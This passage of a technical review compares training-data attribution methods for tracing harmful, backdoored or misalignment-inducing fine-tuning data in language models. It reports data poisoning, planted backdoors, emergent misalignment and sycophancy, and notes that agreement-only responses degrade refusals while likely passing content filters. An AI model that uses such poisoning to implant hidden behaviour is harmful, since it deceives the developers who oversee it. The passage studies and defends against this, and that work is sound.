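| RepSim | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.627 | 0.372 |
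| Gradient dot product | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| DataInf | 0.552 | 0.304 | – | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | – | – |

WildGuard, the best safety classifier, scored 0.827 without the refusals and 0.817 with them, and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.782 and 0.766. Other classifiers did much worse. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.269 and 0.253, below nearly every attribution method in the table.

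The ranking of methods depends on what else is in the training data. On the 8-billion-parameter model, RepSim found the unsafe examples almost perfectly and beat every classifier until the refusals were added. Correcting for curvature made little difference. DataInf's scores were within 0.002 of the gradient dot product's, and EK-FAC's were only slightly higher. Jiao and colleagues used the standard loss, so their test doesn't show whether the log-odds loss that helped EK-FAC find invented facts would help here.

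### Why refusals confuse the methods

Jiao and colleagues attribute RepSim's errors to the refusals' style, and a resemblance could plausibly cause such errors. Two replies about picking locks have similar hidden states because they share a topic, even if one is a refusal. RepSim also cannot give a document a negative score for pushing the model in the opposite direction.

An influence function should do better. Training on a refusal makes the harmful answer less likely, so the refusal's score should be negative. But the score adds up contributions from every token, and only a few tokens express the refusal. In an invented example, the opening words of a refusal contribute −3, while 30 later words explaining why lock-picking can be illegal contribute +0.2 each because the harmful answer uses similar vocabulary. The total is +3, so the refusal ranks among the harmful examples. Nobody has tested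 this explanation on Jiao and colleagues' data, but if it is right, scoring a document by its ten highest-scoring tokens, as Yu and colleagues did, would make the problem worse by discarding the opening words.

A developer who cleans data by deleting everything near the top of such a ranking also deletes some of the examples that taught the model to refuse.

Jiao and colleagues retrained models after removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest, and report that this made the models safer. LESS was the only attribution method they tested this way, so the experiment doesn't show whether a method with a higher detection score also produces a safer model.

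### Adding gradients to hidden states

The group that found that influence functions failed on Llama2's harmful examples later tried to combine the two approaches. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced representation gradient tracing (RepT), which uses the gradient of the loss with respect to a hidden state instead of the parameters. This gradient shows how the hidden state would have to change to make the response more likely, and it has only as many entries as the hidden state, typically a few thousand.

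RepT first chooses a layer. On a small sample of texts, it measures how similar each layer's hidden states are to those of the layer before, and picks the layer where they change the most. If no layer stands out, it uses the last one. It then joins two lists of numbers into a signature for each example:

s(z) = [h(z), g(z)]

Here h(z) is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and g(z) is the gradient at the first token of the response. The score is the cosine between the signatures of the document and the query:

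score(q, z) = (h(q)·h(z) + g(q)·g(z)) / (‖s(q)‖ ‖s(z)‖)

The hidden state h summarises the request, and the gradient g reflects how the response begins. In principle, a method needs both to handle refusals. If one training example complies with a request and another refuses the same request, h is identical for both and only g can distinguish them.

Li and colleagues planted harmful examples in a larger set of ordinary instructions and fine-tuned three models on the mixture. Llama2-7B then gave harmful answers 100% of the time, compared with 0.53% after training on clean data. The table shows how well each method found the planted examples, using a version of the precision-recall score that covers only the top of the ranking.

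| Method | Llama2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.086 | 0.116 | 0.222 |
| DataInf | 0.020 | 0.053 | 0.140 |
| LoGRA | 0.191 | 0.205 | 0.046 |
| LESS | 0.591 | 0.728 | 0.642 |
| RepT | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

In a second test, the planted examples contained a backdoor. RepT scored 1.000 on all three models, and no other method scored above 0.113.

These results are very strong, but the ordinary data came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, rather than from refusals of harmful requests. RepSim also scored 0.989 in Jiao and colleagues' test before they added refusals. Li and colleagues didn't include RepSim among the six methods they compared with RepT, so their comparison doesn't show how much the gradient contributed.

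Judging by the formula, the gradients may contribute very little to RepT's similarity score. If the hidden states have a length of 10 and the gradients a length of 0.1, the gradients can change the cosine by at most about 0.0001. RepT would then rank examples almost entirely by their prompts, and a refusal would score nearly as high as a harmful answer to the same request. Scaling the two vectors to the same length before joining them would prevent this. A test with refusals would show whether the problem matters in practice.

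RepT can also pick out individual words in a training response. It sums the normalised gradients over the whole query response and compares the sum with the gradient at each token of the training response. This takes one backward pass per example, whereas methods based on parameter gradients may need a separate gradient for every token. Li and colleagues say RepT identifies the phrases that "causally influence" the model, but finding planted examples isn't enough to show that.

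### Replacing a test response with a concept

The retraining experiments in *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) come closer to testing causes. The study, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and its collaborators, examined emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was ordinary good answers. The other half was extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to school maths problems, such as one that doubles 48 where the problem says to halve it. A language model then rated the fine-tuned model's answers to other questions from 0 to 100 for how evil they were.

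An ordinary influence function has trouble finding the data behind a harmful response because the loss covers every word of the response. When asked about getting revenge, one fine-tuned model recommended buying a weapon on the black market, but it also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech. The influence function gave high scores to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

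Concept Influence measures the effect on a trait instead. The researcher finds a direction v in the hidden states of one layer that corresponds to the trait. It can come from a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates hidden states with the trait from those without it, or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into features people can often recognise. The strength of the trait in a text q is then

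f(q) = v · a(q)

where a(q) is the hidden state at that layer. Putting f in place of the loss in the usual influence formula gives the effect of extra weight ε on a document:

change in f(q) ≈ −ε · ∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Kowal and colleagues left out the minus sign, which reversed the order of the scores. The calculation also needs text in which to measure the trait. They used the fine-tuned model's most evil responses, taking either the gradient of the single worst one or the average gradient over the worst five, and the choice made little difference.

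For the question about revenge, Concept Influence ranked training data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highly. This ranking looks much more sensible, although it is only one example. The paper reports that the top feature's score was nearly 2,000 times the highest score from the influence function. This comparison means little because the scores have different units, since one method measures a change in a hidden state and the other measures a change in the loss.

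### Two cheaper approximations

Computing gradients takes most of the time. Kowal and colleagues remove them in stages, first replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, then doing the same with the matrix that describes how training on one text moves the hidden states of another. The remaining quantity is how far training on an example would move that example's own hidden state along v.

Projection Difference estimates that push without a gradient, by comparing the training response y with the response y′ that the model would have written to the same prompt x:

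Projection Difference = v · (a(x, y) − a(x, y′))

Vector Filter also leaves out the model's own response:

Vector Filter = v · a(x, y)

Suppose one training response measures 6 along the evil direction and the model's own response measures 1, while in a second example the training response measures 7 and the model's own measures 6.5. Projection Difference scores the examples 5 and 0.5. It therefore ranks the first example higher, which would teach the model something new, whereas Vector Filter ranks the second higher.

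Kowal and colleagues call both methods first-order approximations of Concept Influence, but the simplifications involved are large. Replacing the Hessian with the identity can by itself reverse a ranking, and swapping a gradient for a difference between two responses is justified more by analogy than by derivation.

Vector Filter and Projection Difference are also much faster than the two influence methods. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter, 142 with Projection Difference, 1,170 with Concept Influence and 1,161 with an ordinary influence function. The last two figures exclude the time needed to estimate the inverse Hessian.

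### What happened after retraining

Kowal and colleagues ranked each dataset with all four methods, then retrained with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked examples removed. Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets for Qwen's evil score. The methods that use less compute beat the ordinary influence function on opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples already sound evil. On the maths mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum contains nothing evil for it to detect, so a method has to account for how training on such examples changes the model.

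Concept Influence did less well elsewhere. Projection Difference was best at reducing sycophancy in Qwen on opinions and medical advice. On Llama-3.1-8B, the Vector Filter did well with little compute, and the ordinary influence function generally did worse than the methods that used a concept direction. The direction may therefore help most, and the gradients may become important when the bad data and the bad behaviour have little in common.

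Training on only the top-ranked 10–20% of examples often made a model more evil than training on everything. With insecure code, Kowal and colleagues got an evil score of about 10% from a selected subset and about 1% from the full dataset. But half of the full dataset was good code, so any method that could pick out the insecure half would have raised the score. Comparing the subset with an equal number of randomly chosen insecure examples would show whether some insecure examples raise the score much more than others.

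They also tried the methods on a real dataset, the English part of OpenAssistant, which contains conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. That is a useful result for a method that takes a minute per thousand examples. Some of the reduction in the evil score may have come from training on less data, because the score rose with the amount of data.

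### Changing influential examples instead of deleting them

If removing a method's top-ranked examples has no effect, the method may have chosen the wrong examples, or deleting examples may be a poor way to change the behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried to distinguish these explanations by keeping the same selected examples and varying what they did with them.

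They mainly studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 abstentions, and took the 1,600 examples at each end of the ranking. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and replaced the responses with short templated ones that either declined to answer or agreed to help. They retrained the model for each version, keeping the data in the same order.

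Deleting or doubling the training examples had little effect, and the effect was sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing their weights by other amounts didn't produce a consistent pattern either, although all these changes should have worked according to the influence formula.

Rewriting the responses had a much larger effect. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer after Luo and colleagues replaced 1,600 responses with abstentions.

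| Model | No change | Random examples | Top of ranking | Bottom of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting examples from either end of the EK-FAC ranking raised the share by 7 to 21 percentage points, compared with at most 5.5 for random examples. The ranking therefore identified examples that were useful to rewrite, even though deleting them had no reliable effect. Rewriting also made the models a little too cautious. For OLMo2-7B, the proportion of abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 68% after rewriting examples from the bottom of the ranking, and to 71% after rewriting those from the top.

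The sign of the influence score mattered surprisingly little. Examples at the top of the ranking should encourage abstention and those at the bottom should discourage it, but inserting abstentions worked well at both ends. Ranking by the absolute value of the score worked about as well. EK-FAC seems to have found prompts where the model might either answer or abstain, such as a request for a fictional character's social security number. Training the model to decline a request like that carries over to other unanswerable questions, while training it to decline to write a poem probably doesn't.

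A simpler search might find such prompts too. Luo and colleagues compared EK-FAC with methods including TRAK, gradient similarity and a probe for unanswerable questions. EK-FAC gave the largest lasting effects. The probe did about as well when the new responses agreed to help, but had little effect when they abstained, perhaps because many of the examples it chose already had responses that abstained. The comparison didn't include BM25 or a language model asked to pick out unanswerable questions.

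### The same test on safety

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the model's safety scores on two sets of harmful prompts, where higher is safer.

| Change to the selected examples | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| Deleted, top of ranking | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| Deleted, random | 0.763 | 0.806 |
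| Refusals inserted, top of ranking | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| Refusals inserted, random | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| Agreement inserted, top of ranking | 0.334 | 0.416 |
| Agreement inserted, random | 0.346 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that should have taught the model to refuse did no more damage than deleting random ones. Inserting responses that agreed to comply did severe damage, even though they contained no harmful information, only sentences like "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." A filter that checks responses only for harmful information would probably let them through.

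On WildJailbreak, inserting agreement into random examples was almost as damaging as inserting it into influential ones, so nearly all the damage came from the new responses. The choice of examples mattered much more on HarmBench.

The safer model also did worse on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals. The score fell from 0.516 to 0.252 when refusals replaced the top-ranked responses. It fell just as far when agreement replaced the same responses, so XSTest doesn't measure only excessive caution. Still, Luo and colleagues themselves conclude that the method needs refinement before anyone uses it for safety.

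### When finding the bad data isn't enough

Deletion also has a weak effect when the examples are chosen by methods other than EK-FAC. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee tried to remove habits that OLMo 3 showed after fine-tuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling people that their feelings are valid. They removed the top 10% or 25% of training examples as ranked by EK-FAC, hidden-state methods or a language model judge, then retrained the model. For most habits, this worked no better than removing random examples.

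Most of the habits also appeared when the researchers trained the model only on coding problems. Their best guess is that the model learned these habits in earlier training, and that almost any fine-tuning brought them out by making it act like an assistant. If so, no method could have found the responsible fine-tuning examples, because there weren't any. Refusal was the main exception, and filtering did reduce it. These results fit poorly with Luo and colleagues' results on deletion, but Luo and colleagues removed a much smaller share of the data from a different mixture.

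Rosser and Lee first checked their methods on a problem with a known cause. They trained a model on a mix of 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, which made it misaligned in general. They then used each method to remove 6,000 examples.

| Method | Bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
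| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Hidden-state change | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

The judge, which only read the examples, solved the problem completely. EK-FAC beat random removal by only 1.8 percentage points, a lead that sampling error alone could explain with 800 answers per model.

The labels only roughly predicted the outcome. EK-FAC removed more of the bad advice than the hidden-state method did, so it would have ranked higher on a count of labelled examples alone, but it left twice as many misaligned answers. Either some bad examples did much more damage than others, or the two training runs differed by chance.

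### Choosing a method

A good classifier is enough to remove harmful training data when the harm is visible in the text. It is also the safest choice when the data contains many refusals. Classifiers vary so much in performance that the developer should first test several on a few hundred hand-labelled examples. A language model given written instructions can detect kinds of harm that no existing classifier covers.

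RepSim is useful when the developer has examples of the bad behaviour but can't easily describe it. It can find similar training data quickly, but its top results can include refusals and other false matches. Deleting those results is risky unless a person reads them first and rules out the false matches.

Neither approach is likely to help much when the data doesn't resemble the behaviour, as when training on maths mistakes makes a model evil. Concept Influence is more promising there, but its ranking is still a prediction. Confirming that the data caused the behaviour requires removing it, retraining, and comparing the result with that of removing the same number of random examples, preferably over several runs. This is practical for a fine-tuning set of 64,000 examples.

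Retraining is also the only way to find out that deleting data won't remove the behaviour. If the behaviour persists after retraining without all the data that looks relevant, it may come from pretraining or from thousands of examples that each contribute a little. Rewriting some responses to demonstrate the right behaviour is then more likely to work than deleting more data, though the developer also needs to check that the model hasn't started refusing ordinary requests.

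## Whether a cheap method can stand in for an expensive one

Retraining is practical for a small fine-tuning set, but for a pretraining corpus even scoring the documents takes a lot of compute. Anders and colleagues needed about an hour on 16 V100 GPUs to score 100,000 documents for a single prompt with EK-FAC. They used a small model, OLMo2-1B, with about a billion parameters, and cut every document off at 300 tokens. At that rate, scoring the 365 million documents in C4 for one prompt would take the same GPUs about five months.

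Anders and colleagues estimate that scoring 1,000 prompts against a billion documents would take about 20 days on 1,024 H200 processors, each as fast as 3.27 V100s. Based on their own timings, it would take about 2,000 days. One prompt and 100,000 documents took them 16 V100-hours, so a job 10 million times as large would need 160 million V100-hours. Scoring many prompts together, as Grosse and colleagues did, would reduce this.

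Storing compressed gradients for later queries takes a lot of space. TrackStar's index of C4 is 87 terabytes, or about 240 kilobytes per document, while the text of a typical web page is a few kilobytes. A text index, which lists the documents that contain each word, is usually smaller than the text itself.

A method that needs little compute could replace one that needs a lot if both ranked documents in much the same order. It could also pick out a shortlist for the other method to score, which would only require it to include the right documents, in any order.

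### How often BM25 and EK-FAC choose the same documents

Anders and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 everyday prompts, such as "To open the locked door, you'll need...". Six small models completed the prompts, and each method ranked a random sample of 100,000 web documents for every completion. The developers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma don't publish their training data, so those models may not have been trained on some of these documents.

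On OLMo2-1B, the two methods' top 100 lists had 11% of their documents in common. Two unrelated rankings would share 0.1%, so the overlap is far above chance, but 89 of the 100 documents on each list were missing from the other.

The overlap between the top documents from BM25 and EK-FAC varied a lot from prompt to prompt. For "Renewable energy sources include...", the top three documents were nearly the same. For "If you look closely, you will notice...", which contains no distinctive words, the two methods had no top documents in common. For the prompt about the locked door, the document BM25 ranked third was an irrelevant one about Scrum, a way of organising software projects. EK-FAC ranked it 9,772nd.

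EK-FAC, which includes the Hessian, shared 11% of its top 100 with BM25, while the gradient dot product, which omits it, shared only 1%. This suggests that some of the disagreement between text search and influence comes from poor influence estimates. EK-FAC also did better than the dot product in retraining tests, which fits this explanation, but the higher overlap doesn't prove that EK-FAC is more accurate, because BM25 doesn't measure influence.

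Anders and colleagues ranked documents by the absolute value of their influence, so a document that made the completion much less likely could rank as high as one that made it much more likely. The 11% therefore doesn't measure how well BM25 finds the documents that made the completion more likely.

### What a text filter would lose

The overlap was larger when one of the lists was longer. EK-FAC's top 1,000 contained 34% of BM25's top 100, while BM25's top 1,000 contained 28% of EK-FAC's top 100. EK-FAC's longer list contained the larger share in all six models, though in Gemma3-1B the difference faded further down the rankings.

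Anders and colleagues suggest using BM25 to find candidates and EK-FAC to rank them. If BM25 kept 1,000 documents, only 28% of EK-FAC's top 100 would be among them. The table shows the trade-off between time and documents lost, calculated from their figures on the assumption that the time grows in proportion to the number of documents.

| Documents BM25 keeps | Share of EK-FAC's top 100 kept | EK-FAC time per prompt on one V100 |
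|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 1 minute |
| 1,000 | 28% | 10 minutes |
| 20,000 | about 65% | 3.2 hours |
| 100,000 (no filter) | 100% | 16 hours |

Even a filter that cut the work by only four fifths would lose about a third of the documents. A shortlist of 1,000 was 1% of this sample, but 1% of C4 would be 3.65 million documents. A useful shortlist would be a far smaller share of a real corpus, and these results don't show how much it would miss.

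They also tested filtering more directly. They mixed one method's top 100 documents for each prompt with 100 random ones and used the other method to tell them apart. The score is the probability that a top document beats a random one, so guessing gives 0.5. EK-FAC scored 0.83 at recognising BM25's choices, while BM25 scored only 0.63 at recognising EK-FAC's. (They pooled the scores from all the prompts, and BM25 tends to give higher scores to longer queries, which may have lowered its result.)

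Anders and colleagues present the 0.83 as support for filtering with BM25. It means that EK-FAC usually ranks BM25's choices above random documents. But filtering could exclude documents that EK-FAC would have chosen, and the 0.63 measures that risk. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that BM25 may miss a considerable portion of EK-FAC's top documents.

Losing those documents matters only if they really influenced the model. EK-FAC's ranking is an estimate, and some of its top 100 may be noise that a text filter would be right to remove. Anders and colleagues didn't retrain any models, so we can't tell from their results whether the lost documents were influential or noise.

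### Agreement within and between families

Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods from four families: those that use gradients, those that use the model's own hidden states or attention patterns, those that use separate embedding models, and those that count shared words. They fine-tuned seven models with LoRA on each of five datasets, which covered general instructions, maths, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 fine-tuned models, they compared the methods on 1,000 random documents.

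They measured agreement in three ways:

- Rank correlation shows whether two methods put all the documents in the same order for a query. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.
- Representational alignment shows whether two methods treat the same documents as similar to each other, whatever the query. It runs from 0 to 1.
- Pairwise prediction takes two random documents and uses one method's scores to predict which of them the other method ranks higher. Guessing is right 50% of the time.

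Only methods from the same family consistently predicted each other's pairwise choices with more than 75% accuracy. Between families, accuracy passed 65% only for word counting paired with embedding models. Representational alignment was also generally higher within families. These patterns changed little from one model or dataset to another.

But methods from the same family didn't always agree. The rank correlation was high only between the two embedding models. It was negligible between gradient similarity and a Hessian-corrected score, even though both use the same gradients. On general instructions, the selections of two of the gradient methods predicted each other with only 56% accuracy.

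Schoenegger and Roth explain the combination of low correlation and good pairwise prediction by saying that methods can agree on which of two documents matters more without agreeing on the whole ranking. This can't be the full explanation, because a ranking is nothing more than the set of its pairwise choices. If two rankings have no ties, the share of pairs on which they agree is

(1 + τ) / 2

where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, one of the measures they used. Agreement on 75% of pairs means that τ is 0.5, which is far from negligible.

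The likely reason for the discrepancy is how they made the predictions. They fitted a small model for each query, and this model could learn to reverse a method's scores. Two exactly opposite rankings would then predict each other perfectly. If gradient similarity and the Hessian-corrected score agreed for some queries and disagreed for others, the correlations would cancel out in the average but the prediction accuracy would stay high. (This follows from the definitions and is not something the study reports.)

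### Two conflicting recommendations

Schoenegger and Roth advise using a filter from the same family as the more compute-intensive method, which would rule out BM25 as a filter for EK-FAC. Anders and colleagues, however, recommend filtering with BM25 before running EK-FAC.

The advice to choose a substitute from the same family of methods is based largely on pairwise prediction, which is a poor guide to how well a method filters. Someone using gradient similarity as a filter would have to run the more compute-intensive method first to know whether to reverse the similarity scores for a given query.

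Agreement on random pairs also depends very little on the top of a ranking. Suppose two methods choose the same top 10 documents out of 1,000, in the same order, and rank the rest independently at random. They agree on only about 51% of random pairs, although either method would be a perfect filter for the other's top 10. Low agreement between BM25 and influence scores across a whole corpus therefore doesn't show that BM25 is a bad filter. Better evidence against it is that BM25's top 1,000 missed 72% of EK-FAC's top 100.

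Schoenegger and Roth used a Hessian correction like DataInf's and did not test EK-FAC. Anders and colleagues did not test embedding models as filters.

Using one gradient-based method to filter documents for another also saves little computation unless the documents' gradients already exist, because computing them takes up most of EK-FAC's running time. The practical options are to search an index of compressed gradients or to compute gradients on a smaller model.

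A removal experiment could settle the disagreement. Researchers would rank a whole training set with EK-FAC, then use it to rerank equally long shortlists from BM25, an embedding model and a smaller model's gradients. They would remove each ranking's top documents from the training set, retrain the model several times, and compare how much its answers changed. If the BM25 shortlist gave nearly the same result as the full ranking, the documents it missed would have little effect on the answers. Yu and colleagues have already measured the effect of removing the documents that each method chose on its own, using mT5-small, so their experiment would be a suitable starting point.

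### Learning from 10,000 training runs

A text encoder can also learn from the results of real training runs which documents affect a model. Sun and colleagues trained AirRep this way, starting from GTE-Small, an ordinary embedding model with 30 million parameters.

They first fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each. After each run, they measured the model's loss on a set of test examples. They then trained the encoder on pairs of subsets. For each test example, it had to give a higher score to the subset that had led to a lower loss. They left out pairs with nearly equal losses, where the difference was probably noise.

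The encoder turns each text z into a list of 384 numbers, e(z). To score a subset S for a query q, AirRep takes a weighted average of the dot products:

score(q, S) = Σ αᵢ · (e(q)·e(zᵢ)), where αᵢ = exp(|e(q)·e(zᵢ)|) / Σⱼ exp(|e(q)·e(zⱼ)|)

The weights α stop irrelevant examples from obscuring the few that matter. Suppose one example in a subset of 1,000 has a dot product of 3 with the query and the others have 0. An ordinary average would give that example a weight of 0.1%, but the average weighted by α gives it about 2%.

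Sun and colleagues tested AirRep with the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on four fine-tuning datasets, using examples that AirRep hadn't been trained on. The table compares AirRep with the model it was trained from and with two versions of LoGRA that store different amounts of data per example.

| Method | Numbers stored | Alpaca | Tulu | FLAN | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Small | 384 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.268 |
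| LoGRA | 1,152 | 0.069 | 0.102 | 0.133 | 0.248 |
| LoGRA | 18,432 | 0.124 | 0.149 | 0.198 | 0.268 |
| AirRep | 384 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.211 | 0.461 |

Training on real outcomes helped, since GTE-Small was almost useless on three of the datasets. AirRep beat the larger version of LoGRA by a wide margin on Alpaca and SafeRLHF but only very slightly on Tulu and FLAN.

The test also suits AirRep because it was trained to rank subsets of fine-tuning data by their effect on the loss, and the LDS measures how well a method does that. Much of AirRep's lead came from the weighted average. Its mean score was 0.262 with the weighted average and 0.198 without it, compared with 0.185 for LoGRA. The weighted average helps predict the effect of a group of documents, but tracing an output requires ranking individual documents.

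Once trained, AirRep processes examples about 80 times as fast as the larger version of LoGRA, but training it took about 200 GPU-hours, mostly for the 10,000 fine-tuning runs. Sun and colleagues calculate that a version with much less training would save time overall after about 475,000 examples, but that version only matches the smaller LoGRA. At LoGRA's speed in their comparison, the fully trained version would save time overall after roughly 17 million examples.

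However, a developer may not need to retrain the encoder for each model. The encoder trained on results from Qwen2.5-0.5B also worked well for Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters and for a Llama model.

AirRep takes little compute to reuse, but its encoder takes only the text as input, so its scores for a given prompt and response are the same whichever model produced the response. It can learn what kinds of examples usually help a model, but it can't detect whether a particular model had already learned a fact elsewhere.

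### Working out individual scores from groups

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, designed a method mainly for pretraining data, which AirRep's experiments didn't cover. STRIDE divides the data into many overlapping subsets and learns a small correction to the model's output for each one. If h is the model's hidden state for a text and o is its raw scores for the next token, the corrected scores for subset k are

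oₖ = o + B(h)·aₖ

B is a small network that compresses the hidden state and is shared by all subsets, while each subset k has its own matrix aₖ. Training keeps the original model frozen and adjusts B and the matrices so that each correction improves predictions on its own subset and changes predictions on other text as little as possible.

For a new query, STRIDE applies each correction in turn and records how much the loss falls. It then looks for individual document scores that add up to these results. With y as the list of recorded falls, M as a table of which documents are in which subsets, and w as the unknown document scores, it minimises

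½‖y − Mw‖² + λ‖w‖₁

The first term requires the document scores to match the subset results. The second adds up the sizes of the scores, which favors solutions where most are zero.

Suppose there are four documents, A to D, and the subsets are {A, C, D}, {A, B, D} and {B, C, D}. The loss falls by 0.5 for the first two subsets and doesn't change for the third. One solution is that A scores 0.5 and the others score zero. Another is that A scores 0.4, D scores 0.2, and B and C each score −0.1. STRIDE selects the first because the absolute values of its scores add up to 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the second.

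This lets STRIDE use far fewer subsets than documents. In the largest experiment, 1,000 subsets covered about 11.4 million training examples. But the approach works only if a few documents account for nearly all the effect. If thousands of worked examples each contribute a little to an answer, as Ruis and colleagues' results on mathematical questions suggest, the sparse solution could attribute the whole effect to a few of them.

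Dagli and colleagues say the corrections are fitted to the results of actual retraining, but in their method section they say that no retrained models are needed. Their training formula supports the second description. AirRep learns from the results of real training runs, while STRIDE assumes that a small correction has much the same effect as training on the subset.

STRIDE was compared with other methods on models pretrained from scratch, again using the LDS. TF-IDF is a word-matching score similar to BM25. The times are for the largest model, and those for LoGRA and AirRep were extrapolated from partial runs.

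| Method | LDS, 286 million parameters | LDS, 1.38 billion parameters | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.084 | 0.089 | 8.3 |
| GTE | 0.101 | 0.128 | 3.0 |
| LoGRA | 0.113 | 0.114 | 52.3 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | – | 116.1 |
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.167 | 9.9 |

STRIDE had the highest score at both model sizes and took about a fifth as long as LoGRA. An ordinary embedding model, GTE, also beat LoGRA on the larger model and took only three hours. All of these scores are low, and noise from retraining may account for part of that.

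STRIDE's advantage was less consistent in fine-tuning. It scored higher than AirRep on Alpaca (0.243) and Tulu (0.161) but lower on FLAN (0.193) and SafeRLHF (0.400). Dagli and colleagues give LoGRA results for these datasets that match those of the smaller version in Sun and colleagues' tests. The larger version scored 0.198 on FLAN, slightly higher than STRIDE.

### Finding leaked test problems

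A further experiment by Dagli and colleagues shows why finding the right text differs from finding an influence. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on web text containing hidden copies of problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The models then solved 82–90% of the leaked problems, while their accuracy on the others changed little. The task was to find the copy of each leaked problem in the training data.

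LoGRA put 62% of the copies among its most extreme scores, and combining its list with STRIDE's raised this to 74%. Combining any two lists is likely to find some more copies because the combined list contains more documents. But random lists found only about 1% of the copies, so chance explains very little of the result.

AirRep found more copies than either, but mostly by matching the text. It found 90% of the copies of problems the model had memorised and 94% of the copies of those it hadn't. AirRep is therefore a good way to check whether test problems leaked into the training data, but its score can't be used to tell whether the model learned anything from them.
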